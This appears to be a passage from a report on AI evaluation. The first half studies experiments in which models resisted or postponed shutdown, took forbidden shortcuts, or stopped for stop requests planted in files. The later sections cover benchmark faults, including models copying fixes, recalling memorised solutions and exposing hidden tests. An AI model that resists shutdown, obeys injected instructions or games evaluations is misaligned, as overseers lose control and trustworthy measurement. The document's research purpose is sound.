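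To comply, the model has to keep requesting problems and let the shutdown happen. If it stops responding instead, it has neither finished the task nor allowed the shutdown.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved under different instructions. The researchers tested each set of instructions 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request another problem.

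| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Under this strict measure, a model fails if it tries to submit its answers early or looks around before complying, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

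The researchers then tested the two clarified versions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs, and both always complied when the shutdown came after the task.

The clarified instruction ranked shutdown first and also told the model to keep requesting problems. The researchers added the second change because in some earlier runs, counted as failures in the second row, Gemini had issued no command, apparently in an attempt to accept the shutdown. They didn't test the two changes separately, so the rise from 84% to 100% can't be credited to the ranking alone.

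Another source of failures may have been doubt, expressed in Gemini's written reasoning, about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A judge model found this doubt in 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction (about 307 of all 1,000 runs) and in 89% of those with the plain instruction to comply (about 142 of 1,000). The doubt became rarer overall but appeared in most of the remaining failures. Google DeepMind gives no matching figure for the compliant runs, so it isn't clear how far the doubt caused the failures.

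### Palisade's larger experiment

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%) despite an explicit instruction not to.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction was given priority over "literally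 any other instruction".

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. They call this surprising. A system prompt normally ranks above anything the user types, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes putting the duty to allow shutdown there as a developer's natural response. One possible reason for the result is that models may treat an instruction beside the task as a condition on that task, and one in the system prompt as general background, but the rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

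Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions about AI risk from these trials because they used only one kind of task, the task was harmless, and clearer instructions reduced the resistance. He also argues that the problem lay largely with one model, Grok 4. That fits the results when the instruction was in the user's message, but it is less convincing when the instruction was in the system prompt, where Palisade recorded resistance from o4-mini in 23.4% of trials.

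### Why the two groups got different results

Google DeepMind eliminated resistance to shutdown in its tests, but Palisade did not. Scoring can't explain the difference, because Google DeepMind counted any delay as a failure, while Palisade counted only successful interference. Google DeepMind would therefore have recorded more failures on identical runs.

Wording explains part of the difference. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own version of the test and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. They had built that version from Palisade's released transcripts before Palisade shared its code, so the two environments also differed in small ways. But Palisade's original prompts still produced strong resistance in the rebuilt test, and DeepMind's wording removed it, so it is unlikely that the rebuilt test was too easy.

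The choice of models matters at least as much. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but not Grok 4, which had the highest resistance rate of those Thorstad gives. Only o3 has results available from both groups with the instruction in the user's message, and they are close. Its resistance rate was 2% at Palisade with a plain instruction and zero at Google DeepMind with a clarified one.

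A small replication removes one of these differences by using Palisade's own code and its looser measure. A participant at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses and published the work, did it in a week in December 2025. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs. Palisade's 23.4% is just above the confidence interval of 8% to 22%, so the gap is about as large as chance would normally produce. The participant then adapted Google DeepMind's prompts to Palisade's environment, and o4-mini resisted in none of another 100 runs.

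The clearer prompts also worked for o4-mini in Palisade's environment. The participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so this comparison doesn't show which change was responsible either.

### What zero resistance leaves possible

The replication gives its result of zero with a standard error of 0.0, which makes it look exact. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion is

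standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. For 15 cases in 100 runs, it gives 0.036. If p is zero, the formula always gives zero, even after a single run, so it says nothing about how much uncertainty remains.

A better method is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a run of zeros implausible. If a model resists with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no resistance in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

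p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Result | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 (o4-mini, replication) | 3.0% |
| 0 of 500 (o3 and o4-mini separately, Google DeepMind) | 0.6% |
| 0 of 1,000 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind) | 0.3% |

A two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions, gives slightly higher limits of 3.6% for 100 runs and 0.37% for 1,000.

The fall in the replication was real. If o4-mini had still resisted 15% of the time, the chance of 100 runs without resistance would have been about one in eleven million. But a test of 100 runs could easily have missed a low rate of resistance. A model that resists 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without resisting, and one that resists 2% of the time, like Grok 4 under the strongest instruction, has a 13% chance.

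The 0.3% limit still allows up to 3,000 cases of resistance in a million runs, and it applies only to the same prompt in the same environment. Google DeepMind's researchers say that resistance might return in a modified test or appear if the test is run more times.

### Whether the clearer instruction explained the behaviour

Two explanations would each predict full compliance with the clearer instruction. The model may have been trying to do what the user asked but misjudged which request mattered more, in which case the new wording corrected a misunderstanding. Or it may have understood the request but given more weight to finishing the task, in which case the new wording outweighed that tendency without removing it. *Why did my model do that?*, which describes several investigations into models' motives, rates changing the prompt as the most effective way to check an explanation, but warns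 that it is hard to know what such a change alters.

Compliance when shutdown comes after the task counts against a strong drive to survive, because a model with that drive should resist whether or not it has finished its work. It doesn't show whether resistance during a task comes from misreading conflicting instructions or from a drive to finish the task. Both explanations predict compliance once the task is over, because the instructions no longer conflict and no work remains.

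The news about a replacement is also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's researchers added it to raise the stakes, expecting it to reveal any survival drive. Thorstad treats it as a reason for the shutdown, which could make the request easier to accept. Compliance was already at 100%, so the result shows only that the news did not measurably reduce it.

The instruction in the replication is more informative because it already ranks shutdown above the task. It told o4-mini to "allow yourself to be shut down, even if you have not completed the task", yet the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of runs. An unstated priority is a weak explanation for those runs, though the prompt may have left unclear how to comply or whether the scene was a puzzle.

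In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, a critic similarly argued that someone taking a maths quiz, told to give up their pen if anybody tries to take it, would hardly hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that the test was more like an escape room in which a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. Players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

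If Gemini read the test as a puzzle, its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do when an operator really wanted it to stop. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicting directives among the test features that can produce behaviour that looks interesting but is only an artefact. That is a reason to distrust the test as a measure of self-preservation, but the behaviour could still be harmful, because a model could also mistake a real warning for a puzzle.

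### What both sides accept

The two groups partly agree, despite their different results. A Palisade researcher replied that the resistance came substantially from something like a drive to complete the task, and that Palisade never claimed a survival motive. Google DeepMind's researchers also found that Gemini was trying to finish its task. They accept that this behaviour is a legitimate concern, because nobody can write instructions that cover every situation an agent may meet. They class it as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

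Palisade's researcher also argued that enough searching can turn up a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and probably one that produces it. A result therefore means less the harder researchers had to search for it. Palisade says it found its first case on about the second attempt, which makes it less likely that the behaviour was rare.

Critics of Google DeepMind's interpretation hold that the model resisted shutdown because it reasoned that shutdown was an obstacle to its task, and that any other task could give it the same reason to resist. On this view, an instruction that names shutdown can prevent that resistance, but the same reasoning could still lead to other unwanted actions that no instruction mentions.

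A Google DeepMind researcher replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model pursues only the goals in its prompt, users can also add limits to the prompt and give them priority. A goal acquired in training and carried between conversations would be much harder to control. A critic answered that this distinction is not very reassuring if almost every task gives a model a reason to avoid shutdown.

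This disagreement is about whether a general instruction can replace a specific one. In the same discussion, someone asked whether resistance would vanish if the prompt said only that the model's real goal was to obey the user's intent. Both sides expected it wouldn't. The critic thought an instruction had to name the behaviour, while the researcher thought the model couldn't tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. Stating the intent without giving an order would help to distinguish these views. The prompt could explain, for example, that the scene is not a puzzle and that nobody needs the answers any more. A model that had misunderstood should then comply, while one with a strong habit of finishing might still resist.

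*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, an informal experiment, gives the critics some support. It used different scenarios, in which models could blackmail someone or leak information to avoid replacement. Warnings not to cause harm had little effect, while a ranked list of goals worked better the more specific it became. Gemini 3.0 Pro's rate of misbehaviour dropped significantly only after the list also included an instruction not to rationalise harm. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, even with the original prompts, so the ranking can't explain their good behaviour. The experiment used ten runs per combination of model, scenario and goal, and Claude often recognised that it was being tested.

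### Tests on models from 2026

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a test of ten newer models, found that the clarity of the instructions mattered less than whether the model could finish its task honestly. The models worked in seven simulated workplaces, some with a pending shutdown and others with a shortage of money or computing time. Each workplace had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

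The models appeared to disobey the rule in 4 of 210 runs when it was clear and the approved procedure worked. That number rose to 14 when the rule was vague, and to 37 when the rule was clear but the approved procedure could not succeed. Some of the 14 may not have been disobedience, since a vague rule can reasonably be read in more than one way.

In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, reminding them of the rule cut shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4, and so did giving them an approved way to report that the task was stuck. The reporting option gave the models a legitimate way to stop, much as Google DeepMind's prompt had explained how to accept a shutdown. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, though the true rate for each on this mix of tasks could still be as high as about 1.8%.

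Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested shutdown requests directly on seven models. They took recordings of software work, inserted a request to stop at some point and recorded the model's next response. In the main runs, the model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. In a smaller set of runs, requests arrived as plain text with no way to check them. The researchers also planted stop requests in files and query results that the models read during their work, where the right response was to ignore them. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks:

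| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

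Without a check, the prompt doesn't identify who sent the request, and the right response depends on the sender. Fable 5's 23% may reflect caution about unidentified messages more than reluctance to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the second column, but it also stopped for most of the planted requests. As with the paired car wash questions, a model that stops for any shutdown request, whoever wrote it, would get full marks on a test with only genuine requests.

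The signature check doesn't isolate the effect of missing authority, because the prompt that included it also listed the model's options, such as stopping, postponing and refusing, and added a reminder to each request. Any of these changes could have raised compliance, and the longer prompt may have made the test easier to recognise.

Non-compliance also varied with the wording of the request. Without the check, a warning that the model had used 95% of its token budget, followed by an order to stop, produced the most non-compliance, at 31.1% on Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 3.1% for a request in the name of a human overseer. The budget figure also implies that 5% is left, and Kimi K3 took the warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the main runs, a message saying that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the least non-compliance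 in all three sets of recordings. It removed the reason to continue without ordering the model to stop, which fits the view that unfinished work drives much of the resistance.

Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the sender. Kimi K3 once verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". Doubt about the sender can't explain these cases, and the request was explicit. Such responses made up less than 1% of all responses in each set of recordings, and in a few the model may have chosen the wrong option by mistake. In the recordings of real developers' sessions, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing.

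## Coding benchmarks whose hidden tests ask for more than the task says

In the shutdown tests, researchers could fix an unclear priority by rewriting the instructions. Missing requirements are harder to notice in coding benchmarks, where they are often in grading tests that the model never sees.

### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss its faults. Each task starts with an issue, which is a user's report of a fault or request for a feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the project's code from before anyone fixed the problem. It then has to write a patch, a set of changes to that code. The harness runs two groups of tests on the result:

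- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone
- regression tests, which pass both before and after a good fix and show whether the patch has broken anything else

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test. The developer who originally fixed the issue wrote most of the tests in the first group, and wrote them to check that fix, not every fix that would work.

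OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue asking for pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, to read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The original developer added a function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a function called something else, the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagrams.

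No reader could reliably infer that name from the issue. The task writer left it out, like the supermarket's closing time in Ravi's errands.

### Screening SWE-bench by hand

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each task independently for three faults:

- tests that were too specific or didn't match the task
- descriptions that allowed several readings when the tests accepted only one
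- setup problems, such as the wrong version of Python, that could make a test fail for no good reason

The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified, published in August 2024. Such screening raises scores even if the models stay the same. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 tasks, and 30 of its failures are on tasks whose tests no fair patch could pass. Removing those 30 tasks raises its score from 35% to 50%. But reviewers may also remove tasks that are merely difficult, so part of such a rise can come from the benchmark becoming easier.

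By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks:

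- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint example.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task from the maths library SymPy describes a single issue, but its tests come from a fix for three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks from the description alone, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

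### What the extra requirements did to scores

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent failures like the pylint one by giving models more information. Their benchmark, built at the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. Human writers added to each issue a list of requirements based on what the tests check. If a task needed new or changed functions, they also added an interface section with the names, inputs, outputs and file locations that the tests expect.

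One task is to add Google Books as a source for Open Library, an online catalogue. The requirements give the exact web address the program should send requests to, and the interface section names a function, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect by taking the additions away:

| Model | Full description | Without requirements and interface |
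|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

The paper attributes the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. That must explain part of it, because a function with the wrong name can't pass. But the added text also makes the task easier. The Open Library requirements identify the files to change and specify when the program should use Google Books, which a model would otherwise have to work out itself. A third version with only the names that the tests rely on would have helped to separate the two effects.

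Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their main scores measure how well a model carries out a detailed request, not how well it resolves ambiguity. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats working from an original issue and from an expanded description as different test conditions, and recommends reporting where added requirements came from and when they were added.

### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

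The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark it had recommended and published the results as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes three steps:

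1. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could read the project's code and run its tests. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken.
3. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the filter's analysis. This review identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

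OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher if the filter missed some faults.

The faults fell into four main groups:

| Fault | What is wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the prompt doesn't give | Correct patches fail |
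| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the prompt fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |

The categories overlap; for example, the pylint task could belong in either of the first two rows. The engineers were more likely than the agents to give a task several labels. They also found lenient tests more often, choosing low coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

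### Gaps that the surrounding code can fill

An issue that looks vague on its own can be clear to someone who has the project open, because programmers often leave out details the existing code already settles, such as how the project reports errors. OpenAI therefore gave its investigating agents access to the code. If nearby code and the project's conventions settled a question, the gap was ordinary ambiguity that a model could be expected to resolve. If they didn't, and the tests accepted only one answer, the prompt was underspecified.

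Hidden tests can depend on an intended inference or on a detail omitted from the task. A benchmark can fairly require a model to read the code to find out how a project handles errors, since that is part of a programmer's job, but not to guess the name that another programmer chose for a new function.

A case from Django, a toolkit for building websites, shows why reviewers need to look at the code. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe an issue about a date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The issue doesn't specify what the field should return instead, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the existing code returns whatever the user submitted, so a programmer who follows that example will stop the crash but fail the test.

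### Auditors with different interests

OpenAI builds some of the models evaluated with these tests, and its models' failures look less serious if faulty tests caused them. It published the audit the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also had to withdraw its own recommendation from five months earlier, and one of the four faults it reported makes scores too high.

In an independent audit, Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University looked only for overly strict tests. They gave each task's description and tests to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered that some correct fixes would fail. On tasks already known to have either overly strict or sound tests, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified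 and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

The Purdue audit's 35% for one kind of fault is slightly higher than either of OpenAI's figures for all four kinds. OpenAI's filter may have missed some strict tests. The Purdue judges couldn't see the code, so they may also have flagged gaps that a project's conventions would fill. Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they couldn't measure the judges' false-positive rate on that benchmark. Their audit also wasn't fully independent of OpenAI, which made one of the judges and supplied many of the human labels used to check them.

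Two other audits came from companies with a stake in the results. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, checked 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. It found that the tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Scale AI had an incentive to defend SWE-Bench Pro, its own benchmark, but also found widespread faults. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Scale AI and its partner Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. About half of the 480 had problems with the grading software or the test environment, while 141 had tests with unstated requirements. All four audits found a substantial problem, but they counted different things, so their percentages can't establish how common strict tests are.

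OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, but the prompts in these may still leave out requirements. DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and reviewed, yet *TestJack* (2026) classes 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts as underspecified. Each of the 29 left out a requirement that most of the successful models had ignored. These models still passed, but the omissions left it unclear whether their patches were right.

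### Loosening the tests or completing the description

An evaluator can repair an overly strict task by making the tests accept more solutions or by stating the missing requirement in the prompt. Aggarwal and Hu tried the first approach by having Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 highest-scoring submissions. These patches had passed the regression tests but failed the tests for the fix itself, and 61% of them passed the looser tests.

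Weakening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers also had Claude loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of failed patches then passed, most of them on five tasks. The researchers read a sample from those five and found that in four tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. Counting all of the 61% as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission and change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, but Aggarwal and Hu treat those gains as an upper bound.

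Dan and colleagues kept the tests but changed the task descriptions. One task, from the security scanner vuls, is to list the applications on a Mac. The original instructions were to use the folder's name if the scanner couldn't read an application's name, so models reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No model had passed this task in the earlier runs. After engineers added that the ".app" ending should be removed and unreadable fields left empty, all five systems tested passed.

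The engineers' rule was to state in the task every behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original fix produces it. If a test depended on how the original code was written, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then had to solve the repaired task from its text alone.

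That check shows that a description contains enough information, but not whether it contains too much, since an engineer could also pass by copying a solution from the text. Some of the original descriptions did contain too much. One specified which block of code to change inside which function, and the engineers rewrote it to cover only the required behaviour.

Automated repair has trouble adding missing requirements to a task without leaking the solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks used for training. The researchers accepted a repair only if two models found no leaked solution and the task then passed a second audit. Of 588 attempts, 184 succeeded.

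### Remembering what the prompt leaves out

The top SWE-Bench Pro score of 80.3% is surprisingly high if about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The model with that score solved 587 tasks and failed 144. OpenAI's agent review found 200 broken tasks, about 30 of them mainly because the tests were too lenient. The other 170 or so had faults that should make good patches fail. Even if all 144 failures were on those tasks, the model must have passed at least about 26 of them.

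A model can pass hidden tests that require an unstated detail by guessing the detail, working it out from the code, copying it or recalling it from training. Recall is possible because developers train models on public code that often includes the original fix. OpenAI found signs of recall in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had considered almost impossible. For one Django task, the tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included the line, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." The option first appeared in Django 4.1, and the model treated the code it was working on as an unfinished version of that release.

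A simple formula shows how memory can distort a comparison between models:

score = (1 − f) × a + f × r

A model's score is (1 − f)a + fr, where f is the share of tasks that are incomplete because they omit a requirement, r is the model's success rate on those tasks, and a is its success rate on the rest. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are incomplete and two hypothetical models both solve 90% of the others. If the first model has never seen the original fixes and solves 10% of the incomplete tasks, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the second has seen many of the fixes and solves 60% of the incomplete tasks, it scores 84%, and its ten-point lead comes entirely from having seen them.

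To look for memorised tasks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also reports evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but gives no figure for how much this raises scores.

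Looking up the fix during the test has a similar effect. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

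Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2. However, the public fixes for these tasks are older than the models tested, so a model could have learned them in training and used them even with internet access blocked. The repaired prompts include the requirements that were missing, so a model no longer needs to have memorized those, but it could still have memorized the solution.

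To distinguish memory from inference, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the missing details, first from the issue alone and then from the issue and the code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that produces an arbitrary detail without the code has probably seen it before. Models would not have to guess if they could ask for the missing details, as in the *Ambig-SWE* experiment, but these benchmarks provide nobody to answer.

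### A score that rose from 42% to 95%

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description. In its example from Terminal-Bench, the task was to write a script, and the tests looked for the script in a location the prompt didn't specify. Anthropic also advises that if a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is probably broken. The vuls task fits that pattern. But this check can miss a broken task if a model has memorized the missing detail and passes.

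One of Anthropic's examples is CORE-Bench, where an agent reruns the code behind a scientific paper and answers questions about the results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks with random results that couldn't be reproduced exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After fixes and a switch to a less restrictive agent harness, the model scored 95%.

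Most of Opus 4.5's rise to 95% on CORE-Bench came from changing the harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that replacing the benchmark makers' own harness with Anthropic's Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78% before they corrected any grading. The makers added the last 17 points by accepting eight answers that the grader had wrongly rejected, some because the task allowed more than one valid reading, and by removing a task whose data was no longer online. They describe checking only Opus 4.5's answers by hand, so comparing its 95% with other models' uncorrected scores would give it an unfair advantage.

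## What evaluators need to report with a score

Claude Opus 4.5 has scored 42%, 78% and 95% on CORE-Bench, depending on the harness and grading used. A reader who sees only one of these scores needs to know which harness and grading produced it. On other tests, a single model's scores have differed at least as much because of differences in set-up that the score alone doesn't show.

### Three versions of one exam

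In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test in both cases was MMLU, the four-option exam. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains what went wrong. Three programs for running MMLU were in use, one from the exam's creators at Berkeley, one from Stanford and one from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI. Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, tried all three on the same models. These are some of the results, in percent:

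| Model | Berkeley's program | Stanford's program | EleutherAI's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B came first with two of the three programs, and Falcon-40B came first with the third. EleutherAI's program lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones, so adding a fixed number of points could not convert one set of scores into another.

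The three programs used almost the same prompt. Each showed the model five solved examples, then a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Berkeley's prompt opened with a line saying that the questions were multiple choice and naming their subject, such as US foreign policy. Stanford's kept that line and added the label "Question:" before the question. EleutherAI's dropped the line and used two labels, "Question:" and "Choices:".

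The scoring rules differed more. Berkeley's program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as the answer. Stanford's took whatever the model was most likely to write next, so a model got no credit if some other word was more probable than all four letters. EleutherAI's compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

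A rule based on complete answers can favour short ones. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.5 and the letter D a probability of 0.2, and then gives each word of either answer a probability of 0.9. If answer A has 20 words and answer D has five, the totals are

A: 0.5 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.06

D: 0.2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.12

Berkeley's rule picks A, while the complete-answer rule picks D because D is shorter. Evaluators can correct for length by averaging the log probabilities, which selects A again in this example.

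The scoring rule is the more likely cause of LLaMA-65B's 15-point drop, given how much scores moved when Hua and colleagues changed only how answers were scored. But EleutherAI's program also used a different prompt, and Hugging Face didn't try that prompt with Berkeley's rule. Volunteers later changed EleutherAI's program to match Berkeley's, so a score labeled "MMLU, EleutherAI's program" could come from either of two different tests. Hugging Face avoided that confusion by listing the exact version of each program it used.

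### Two harnesses and three time horizons

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players are meant to infer the rules and the goal. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

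A game takes many turns, and the harness determines what the model retains from earlier ones. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Neither harness gives the model the rules of a game, so the higher score doesn't come from a hint.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
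|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also used different reasoning-effort settings, maximum for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. When both harnesses use the same setting, their scores differ by 36 points at maximum and 45 at high.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own features. Both aims are reasonable, but scores from the two harnesses aren't comparable. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness,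 on which the new model scored 62.7%, still a large improvement. The harness affects Sol's score too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the increase to retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

GPT-5.6 Sol also has three scores on a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by using its trial submissions to expose a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three rules for handling those attempts:

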